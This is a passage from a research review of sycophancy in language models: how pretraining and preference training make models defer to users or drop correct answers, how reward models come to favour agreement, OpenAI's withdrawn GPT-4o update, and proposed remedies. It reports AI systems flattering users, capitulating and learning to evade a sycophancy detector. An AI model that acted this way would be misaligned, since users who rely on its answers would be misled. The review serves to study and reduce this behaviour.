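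That figure describes the order of the sources, not the strength of their influence. In the base models, only one or two logits (the log-odds units of the gap) separated the strongest sentence from the weakest. Much of the effect came from simply mentioning a letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Compared with this neutral mention, an endorsement from a professor or the user added about one logit in a base model. Post-training raised this to between two and four logits in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the two lineages built on Llama 3.1. Base models therefore defer mildly to users and experts, and some post-training recipes make this tendency several times stronger.

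In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for sycophancy and other personality traits from the internal states of pretraining checkpoints and added them to the finished OLMo 3 7B Instruct. The sycophancy directions from five checkpoints, taken after 210 billion to about a trillion tokens of pretraining, all raised the judged sycophancy of the model's replies, but only two of the increases were statistically significant. This suggests that a base model may acquire a usable representation of sycophancy early in pretraining. It doesn't show that the base model behaves sycophantically, because a model needs some representation of flattery to predict text that contains it.

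### Capitulation in conversation

Yao and colleagues also tested how models respond when the user questions a correct answer. After the model answered, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative answer. All the models ran in chat format for this test. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, which left three base models.

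Those three base models mostly kept their answers. The researchers sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by how firmly the model held them. The base models abandoned at most 20 per cent of the answers in each fifth, except in Qwen2.5's two least firm fifths, and almost none in the firmest. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest. Capitulation was already present after SFT, before preference training, in both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that stage and DPO weakened it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew with DPO and again in the final model.

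Naming an alternative made the objection much more effective. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 gave up all its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the reply as evidence should give up loosely held answers more readily than firm ones. Base models also switched. Llama 3.1's did so on about half of the questions, however firmly it had held the answer. The claim that post-training introduces capitulation is therefore strongest for objections that name no alternative.

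Much larger models also respond differently to the two kinds of objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled conversations with eleven frontier models. The models' ranking when replies asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to their ranking when replies only challenged the answer. A model that withstands "Are you sure?" may still give in when the user proposes a different answer.

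### The opposite result for deference

In their July paper, Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models generally follow cues much less than their post-trained versions. They tested seven cues, which were an answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant argument, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, two kinds of misleading pattern in the examples, and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. Only the user's suggestion involves the kind of deference that Yao and colleagues measured.

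Except for Qwen2.5, the base models flipped only 0.2 to 4 per cent as many times as their post-trained versions. These raw counts exaggerate the difference because the base models had far fewer correct answers to abandon. A fairer comparison divides the flips by the number of questions on which a model flipped or held firm.

| Model family | All cues: base | All cues: post-trained | User's suggestion: base | User's suggestion: post-trained |
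|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 46.9% | 0.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 49.8% | 8.4% | 36.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 64.7% | 7.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 13.2% |

The difference remains large even for the user's suggestion alone. Yao and colleagues tested four of the same five model families with nearly the same sentence and found that base models flipped their answers more often than the models trained from them.

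Chat format alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. When Yao and colleagues put their base models into chat format, no sentence's push changed by more than 1.3 logits. But they also began the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which made a letter the natural next token. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter and compared the scores of the letters A to P directly after the prompt. This may have prevented most base models from answering questions they could otherwise answer. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, Llama 3.1's base model answered 64 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, nearly as many as the post-trained model's 67 per cent. In the MMLU part of the suggestion test by Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3.1's base model flipped or held firm on only 159 questions, compared with 971 for the post-trained model. The figures were 226 and 810 for OLMo 2, and 105 and 751 for Mistral.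 Only Qwen2.5's base model came close to its post-trained version, with 833 against 1,000, and it was also the only base model that flipped often.

A base model that favours one letter whatever the question will sometimes be right by luck. It will then keep that letter when a cue appears, and the researchers will count this as resistance. This could explain the low flip rates of the other four base models, though the counts alone can't prove it. The plain-text results in the same group's October paper also suggest that the set-up hid some of the base models' deference.

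Base models' activations give some support to both sides. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the questions on which their post-trained versions had changed or kept their answers, and tried to tell the two groups of questions apart from the activations. They scored 0.70 when the questions included the user's suggestion and 0.54 when they didn't, where 0.5 is chance, so the suggestion did affect the base models' activations. The five other cues in this comparison improved the score by only 0.03 on average. Yao and colleagues didn't test those cues, and it remains unclear how far post-training creates a tendency to follow them.

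The steering results suggest that the cues work partly through separate mechanisms. Subtracting a cue's direction restored from 7 per cent of the lost answers in Llama 3.1 to 20 per cent in Qwen2.5. Gupta and colleagues limited the steering strength so that at least 90 per cent of the answers that were correct despite the cue stayed correct. On prompts without a cue, accuracy stayed between 94 and 98 per cent. In a further test on Llama 3.1 with stronger steering, subtracting the matching cue's direction restored 29.2 per cent of the lost answers, compared with an average of 21.9 per cent for other cues' directions. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer both anchor the model to an option, yet their directions in Llama 3.1 were partly opposed.

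Gupta and colleagues found that the directions in OLMo 2 after SFT were already close to those in the final model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means identical. Their results therefore also suggest that most of the change happened before preference training, even if those results underestimate what the base model could do.

### Do base models capitulate?

Huang and Cai disagree with Yao and colleagues about capitulation. In most of the 30 lineages they followed, deference and capitulation were present before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B's base model, an opposing opinion raised the probability of abandoning a verdict by 0.54 compared with a neutral reply. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its earliest public pretraining checkpoint. Apertus 8B fits Yao and colleagues' account better, because the same measure rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT. Across 29 lineages,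 the median change from base to released model was only 0.11, and the measure rose in some lineages and fell in others.

The two experiments differ in ways that could produce this conflict. Yao and colleagues let each model give its own answer, usually from four options, and counted only correct answers. Huang and Cai inserted the first verdict, so a model often had to defend one it would not have chosen. Their questions also had just two possible verdicts, so a user who says "I don't think your answer is right" has in effect named the alternative. Naming an alternative is what moved Llama 3.1's base model in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Yao and colleagues also note that their base models were less firm on the one dataset whose questions had two options. These results don't show how a base model would defend its own answer to a moral question with two possible verdicts.

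Yang and colleagues report even higher rates for base models. They asked mathematical and medical questions, let the models write out their answers, and then replied with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. The three base models abandoned 59 to 78 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 51 to 61 per cent after SFT. They did not test a neutral reply as a control, so some of these reversals may be due to instability rather than capitulation.

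The figures in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) probably aren't evidence about base models, though Yao and colleagues cite them as such. The paper reports that Gemma 3 4B dropped 40.7 per cent of its correct answers when challenged, and Llama 3.2 3B dropped 51.7 per cent. However, it uses the label "Base" for a model without steering, and its sample reply, which opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!", reads like a post-trained assistant's.

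### How much preference training adds

Preference training can still make a model considerably more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 MMLU questions that OLMo 3 7B could answer correctly and challenged each of its answers with replies such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model abandoned 12 per cent of its correct answers after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on the same model's checkpoints and found much smaller increases after DPO.

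| Sycophancy of OLMo 3 7B (per cent) | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Is too accommodating in personal advice (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Drops a correct answer after a challenge (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12 | 32 | similar to DPO |

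The first and last rows both measure capitulation, but their values after SFT differ fivefold. The rebuttals in the first test included arguments and citations, which may have led the SFT model to abandon so many answers that DPO had little further effect. Blank and colleagues did not compare against a base model, so their result shows that preference training amplified the behaviour, not that it created it. They also found that DPO slightly reduced capitulation in Tülu 3, whose developers built their preference data differently. The next section covers how preference data can reward agreement.

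Across three models and three tests, Yang and colleagues found that the SFT checkpoint had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score of the checkpoint after preference training. This percentage sometimes understates the contribution of preference training because it includes agreement already present in the base model. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3 went from 72.1 per cent in the base model to 84.8 after SFT and 92.0 after DPO, so DPO added 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained, more than a third. This was the largest contribution from preference training in the nine comparisons, and in five of them preference training added nothing or lowered the score. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion questions, 11.7 points, came from the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers rather than agreement.

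SFT had more opportunity than preference training to shape these models, since it used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four datasets that most strongly activated the sycophancy direction in each model were also SFT datasets, many of them built around personas. But much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had themselves been through preference training. A new model may learn sycophancy by imitating their answers before its own preference training begins. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence because the frontier models' training data are not public.

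### Small models and one-letter answers

Most of the checkpoints in these studies have 3 to 9 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated their tests of deference, but not the conversational tests, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Both the push and the extra firmness from post-training persisted. De Marez and colleagues observed a reversal with size, which is a reason not to extend the results for small models to frontier systems.

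Most of the measurements also come from a single letter or verdict, given without any reasoning first. Yang and colleagues did score written answers, but they relied on other language models to judge them. A model that reasons before it answers can recover from a suggestion or build a case for it, as a later section discusses. In a pilot where Gupta and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, the directions they found were much weaker and had little in common with those from one-letter answers.

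## How does preference training make a model agree more, and how can that be corrected?

Preference training made some of the models in the previous section more sycophantic and others less. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training makes a model agree more when the reward model scores agreeing answers above ones that correct the user, and less when it scores agreeing answers lower. Those scores depend on the people whose choices the reward model learned to predict.

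### From raters to a reward model

Take the user who writes "I think 17 × 24 is 418". Some of the answers a model might give agree with this, and others correct it. To turn raters' choices between such answers into rewards, developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of raters choosing answer $y$ over answer $y'$ to a prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

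$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

The difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds of winning, so answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 62 per cent of the time, its reward must be about 0.5 higher, because log(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49.

A prompt has many possible answers, so Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model can match the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward if and only if this average is positive. The average can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then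 wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the correcting answers get the higher average reward.

When the reward model can't match the raters exactly, the result holds only if the raters' bias is large compared with the model's error. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where no single set of scores could reproduce the raters' choices. The average log-odds favours agreement, but the fitted reward favours correction.

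### From the reward to the model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning then looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high rewards without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$, which is usually the SFT checkpoint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL term measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved, and a larger $\beta$ means that training pushes harder for reward. The best solution has a simple form:

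$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Now let $A$ be 1 when an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 when it doesn't. The change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

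Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the starting model would give, the agreeing ones tend to carry larger weights. If training pushes only gently, it is enough to compare average rewards. Agreement then rises when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid A = 1] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid A = 0]$$

which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees with the false product 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones in 62 per cent of comparisons, which would give every agreeing answer a reward of 0.5 and every correcting answer a reward of 0.

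| Strength of training (β) | Weight of an agreeing answer | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 65% |

A mild preference among raters can thus turn a model that agrees one time in five into one that agrees about two times in three. The starting rate also matters, because a model that is nearly certain of the right answer gives few agreeing answers for training to amplify. If the model had agreed 1 per cent of the time, training at β = 2 would have raised that to only 2.7 per cent.

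Comparing average rewards can mislead when training strongly optimises for reward, because the exponential weights favour the very highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1 in 100 has a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 1 the share of agreeing answers rises from 20 to 36 per cent. At β = 3 it falls to 6 per cent, because most of the probability has moved to the rare corrections with a reward of 3. Similarly, a few highly rewarded flattering answers could make a model more sycophantic even if agreement had the lower average reward.

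A developer can also use the reward model without further training through best-of-N selection, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. The choice depends only on how the answers rank, so even a tiny advantage in reward can have a large effect. In the example with rewards of 0.5 and 0, best-of-N selection picks an agreeing answer whenever the samples include one, so with N = 4 the model would agree 59 per cent of the time.

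These formulas assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Real training only approximates these conditions, so the theory needs testing on real reward models.

### Do reward models score agreement higher?

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a hesitant suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the assistant's earlier answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

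The agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions, so the bias could increase both capitulation and deference. Training with these reward models would therefore push a model towards correction on most prompts, but towards wrongly agreeing on a large minority.

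The researchers next checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. A different model, an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, wrote N responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. As N grew, the chosen response was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Some of this is built into the design, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. But the result shows that a gap measured on responses written to instructions also predicts sycophancy in responses that another model writes without those instructions. A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, as the theory would predict if the reward favoured agreement overall.

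The size of the gap is less certain than its effect. A model instructed to support the user may also write in a warmer or more assured tone, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured advantage may come from tone. Some prompts are also poor examples of false beliefs, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### What do raters choose?

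In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) published the first large analysis of raters' choices. They described pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a regression to predict which one the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so the data rewarded both qualities, and the outcome for any one prompt depended on which counted for more.

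But agreement isn't always a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates cases in which the user was right from cases in which the user was wrong. A language model judged the user's claims and graded responses in three preference datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92 per cent of 299 test items. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

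| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the raters' preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, however, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, voters favoured agreeable responses most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid.

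Even if raters favour agreement only when the user is right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement with false claims. If most users in a dataset are right, the model can learn that agreement earns high scores without learning that the claim has to be true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the three datasets to test it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

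On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. The theory shows how this could reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the old signal scores agreement 0.3 lower than correction, and the new one scores it 0.8 higher. A mixture of 60 per cent old and 40 per cent new then favours agreement by 0.14, even though the old signal still has more weight.

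OpenAI's checks before release also failed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company launched it anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, which compare versions on live users. These tests were a poor safeguard against this fault because, like the new reward signal, they mostly measured what users liked at the time.

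This is the best-known case in which a developer has blamed a reward for sycophancy, but the evidence is the company's own diagnosis, not a controlled experiment. The behaviour was also mostly flattery and emotional validation, so it is weak evidence of how the update affected factual answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its core training techniques and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

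### Accepting impossible problems

Preference training may also make models more willing to accept a faulty question. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* describes a test of self-contradictory synthetic mathematics problems. A sound response would point out the contradiction, but GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, behaved sycophantically on 36 per cent of the problems at its high reasoning setting. The figure was 70 per cent among the problems that the researchers judged it competent to handle. Sycophantic failures became more common after the researchers applied SimPO, a preference-training method related to DPO.

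The comparison before and after SimPO links the increase to preference training more directly than the GPT-4o case does, but it doesn't show that the increase happened because raters liked agreement. A model trained only on solvable problems may also learn to answer every question, and preference data that favour complete solutions over objections could strengthen that habit.

### Penalising agreement

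If the reward gives agreement an undeserved advantage, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose a corrected reward for prompts that contain a false claim:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\, A(x,y)$$

They also work out how large the penalty must be to stop training from increasing agreement. If $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of its correcting answers, then

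$$\lambda^{*}(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

In the first worked example, at β = 2, the penalty is log(2.72)/2 = 0.5. This exactly cancels the advantage of the agreeing answers, so agreement stays at 20 per cent instead of rising to 40. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model ordinary preference training would have produced. The penalty should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the training teaches. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim.

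$A$ is the difficult part, because a working detector has to recognise both that the user's claim is false and that the response endorses it. Penalising all agreement would teach a model to contradict users who are right. A response can also endorse a claim without saying so, for instance by helping with a plan that depends on it. Because training reinforces responses that earn high rewards, it will tend to produce endorsements that the detector misses. In principle the penalty covers both deference and capitulation, since the prompt can include an earlier exchange, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it in training.

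Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran a small test of a related penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used only 398 labelled examples to train a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise sycophantic responses from a reward model's internal states. Examples about opinions alone would have taught the probe to flag every agreement, so they added film reviews with a clear positive or negative sentiment and labelled a response sycophantic only when both the user and the response were wrong.

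They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used best-of-N selection to choose feedback on 300 poems. The user said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem" before asking for comments. With the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the feedback followed the user's taste more closely as N grew to 32, but with the penalty it did so less closely.

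The method needs access to the reward model's internals, and Papadatos and Freedman left measuring its effect on feedback quality to later work. Best-of-N selection is also an easier test than reinforcement learning, which can change the model's responses over thousands of steps until they evade the probe. The user gave an opinion before the model responded, so the experiment tested a form of deference but not capitulation.

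### Separating truth from the user's opinion

Another remedy leaves the reward unchanged and adds fine-tuning examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. Wei and colleagues introduced this method in their 2023 study of PaLM. According to Papadatos and Freedman's summary of the results, fine-tuning four versions of Flan-PaLM on such data cut sycophancy by an average of 20 per cent on questions about language-processing research, but didn't help on questions about politics or philosophy.

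A newer test found a larger effect in a small model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the method to SmolLM, presenting each training item in both of the test's conditions, always with the correct answer as the target. On 100 held-out items, the sycophancy rate fell from 24 to 1 per cent. Accuracy rose from 77 to 99 per cent in one condition and from 97 to 98 per cent in the other, so the model became less sycophantic without getting worse at the task.

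The two results are compatible because the SmolLM test used held-out items similar to its training items, whereas the questions about politics and philosophy covered new subjects. A model can learn to ignore opinions in a familiar format without learning to do so everywhere. The method also requires questions with known answers, which excludes many of the moral and personal conversations in which people most want agreement. Both tests concern opinions or cues in the prompt, so the evidence is again about deference.

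### Training for consistency

Consistency training does not need an answer key. The developer records the model's answer to a question asked without any suggestion from the user, then trains the model to give the same answer when the suggestion is present. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to write the same response with and without the suggestion. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to have similar internal states on the part of the text that the two prompts share.

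They compared both with two alternatives. The first was DPO, with the model's answer to the plain question as the preferred response and its answer to the question with the suggestion as the rejected one. The second was SFT on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO | SFT on older responses |
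|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

BCT helped every model, though it added only 3.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini 13 points worse, even though the DPO training pairs favoured the answers given without the user's suggestion.

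Consistency training did little harm to general knowledge. Gemini's score on MMLU fell from 90.3 to 89.1 per cent with BCT and to 87.8 per cent with ACT, while the Gemma models' scores mostly held steady or improved slightly. SFT on the older responses did much more damage, cutting Gemini's score to 66.4 per cent. A developer who reuses an old set of model-written corrections may therefore reduce the model's abilities along with its sycophancy.

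Consistency training can't make a model more accurate than it already is on the plain question, and if the plain answer is wrong, it trains the model to repeat the mistake. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might also learn to ignore too much. They measured resistance only to wrong suggestions, so a model that disregarded everything its users said would have scored very well. All the suggestions came before the model's answer, and Gemini ran without its reasoning mode, so the experiments didn't test how the method affects a model's capitulation after it has answered, or a model that reasons first.

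### Changing who labels the data

The theory suggests examining the raters, who may choose an agreeing response because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. For example, someone who believes that 17 × 24 is 418 will probably mark the correct answer, 408, as wrong. If this conjecture is right, having independent raters compare the responses would produce a less sycophantic reward model, which should reduce both deference and capitulation.

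The dataset comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge responses to their own questions, and they showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the responses. A proper test would have question writers and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses, then train a model on each set of judgements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest rebalancing existing data so that cases where the user is wrong don't reward agreement. This would cost less than collecting new labels, but they haven't tried it.

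Replacing human judges with AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, but it may have helped with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on synthetic preferences. Papadatos and Freedman found that best-of-N selection with Starling-RM made feedback on poems less sycophantic even without their penalty. They suggest this may be because the training data lacked direct human bias, or because the 7-billion-parameter reward model was too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

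Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that AI judges can also introduce their own bias. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. Each set had a counterpart that emphasised the opposite value. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on each set for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

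The models inappropriately agreed with the user in 39.9 per cent of test cases when the judge emphasised these values, 36.9 per cent when it emphasised their opposites, and 37.9 per cent when it was neutral. The gap between the first two rates had been only 0.3 points after ten training steps, so training amplified a bias in the instructions much as the theory describes for a bias in human choices. The researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy, whereas 20 values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Even so, the experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to check a judge's instructions for phrases that equate support with agreement.

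### What if the model was sycophantic already?

Correcting the reward can't be the whole remedy if models are already sycophantic after SFT, as Yang and colleagues found. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, dropped correct answers after rebuttals 24.5 per cent of the time before SFT and 53.4 per cent after it. Preference training then lowered the rate to 48.0 per cent. In Tülu 3, preference training lowered it from 50.9 to 45.1 per cent.

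These results don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theory, which takes the starting model as given and describes only what preference training adds. But they limit what the proposed penalty can achieve, since it is designed to hold agreement at the starting model's rate. In Blank and colleagues' test, holding OLMo 3's capitulation at its SFT level would have prevented a 20-point increase under DPO. In Yang and colleagues' test of the same model, holding it at that level would still have left the model giving up three in five correct answers after an objection.

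Yang and colleagues also found that the chosen responses in all three models' preference data activated a sycophancy direction more strongly than the rejected ones, so the data seemed to favour sycophancy even in models whose measured capitulation fell. The direction may partly track something else, because the datasets that activated it most contained many cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad". Preference data can also teach accuracy and firmness, which may outweigh a mild reward for agreement.

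A developer could use a larger penalty to push agreement below its starting rate. If the model in the first worked example had started at 60 per cent agreement, a penalty of 1.5 at β = 2 would bring it down to 17 per cent. In theory, then, changing the reward can reduce sycophancy that SFT introduced, but only if the new reward favours correcting the user as well as removing the raters' bias. That would take the model further from what ordinary preference training would have produced and make errors in the agreement detector more harmful.

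The alternative, which Yang and colleagues recommend, is to curate the pretraining and SFT data, but they haven't retrained a model on a curated set. Raters' biases might also have entered the SFT data through the older models that wrote much of it, but one preliminary check didn't support this. In that check, a separate dataset of human preferences activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did.

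The prompt also affects how much a released model agrees. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent, so developers can evidently produce assistants that rarely agree when they shouldn't, but the comparison doesn't show which part of their training made the difference.

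## Why do models hedge in the wrong places, and can training correct it?

Models often hedge when their answers are reliable and sound certain when they are guessing. Training accounts for much of this. A base model fitted closely to its training text will produce some falsehoods phrased as fact, and most benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know". Post-training changes both how confident a model is and how often it hedges, and one can change without the other. Generating text from left to right seems to play a smaller part, though researchers have tested this less.

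### Wording, confidence and abstention

Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "possibly". Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Researchers estimate it from token probabilities, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Abstention means declining to answer. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, whatever words it uses. For example, when its confidence is 0.7, it is right about 70 per cent of the time.

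Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, give examples of a model's wording not matching its confidence. They asked OLMo 2 13B who directed the film *Two of Us*, and it answered Bruce Beresford without hedging. When the prompt also asked for expressions of uncertainty, the model named John Henderson instead, so it was evidently guessing. It correctly named Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else* with both prompts, but when asked to express uncertainty, it added that he might have shared the credit.

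To measure this mismatch, the researchers compare how certain a claim sounds, $D$, with the share of the model's other answers that don't contradict it, $C$. The claim's faithfulness is $1 - |D - C|$. The overall score gives equal weight to every level of $C$, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55 to 0.59.

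Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with accuracy. They collected people's ratings of how confident various sentences sounded and trained a small model to predict those ratings. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the confidence conveyed by GPT-5-mini's wording differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. Prompting the model to hedge when uncertain cut the gap to 34 points, which is still large.

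Models hedge in the wrong places partly because they are poor at putting probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions from another system and asked them to choose a phrase such as "unlikely" or "very likely". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prediction again, but they sometimes chose a weaker phrase for a higher probability. Giving them the probability directly, instead of having them work it out from samples, did not solve the problem.

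### Why pretraining produces confident falsehoods

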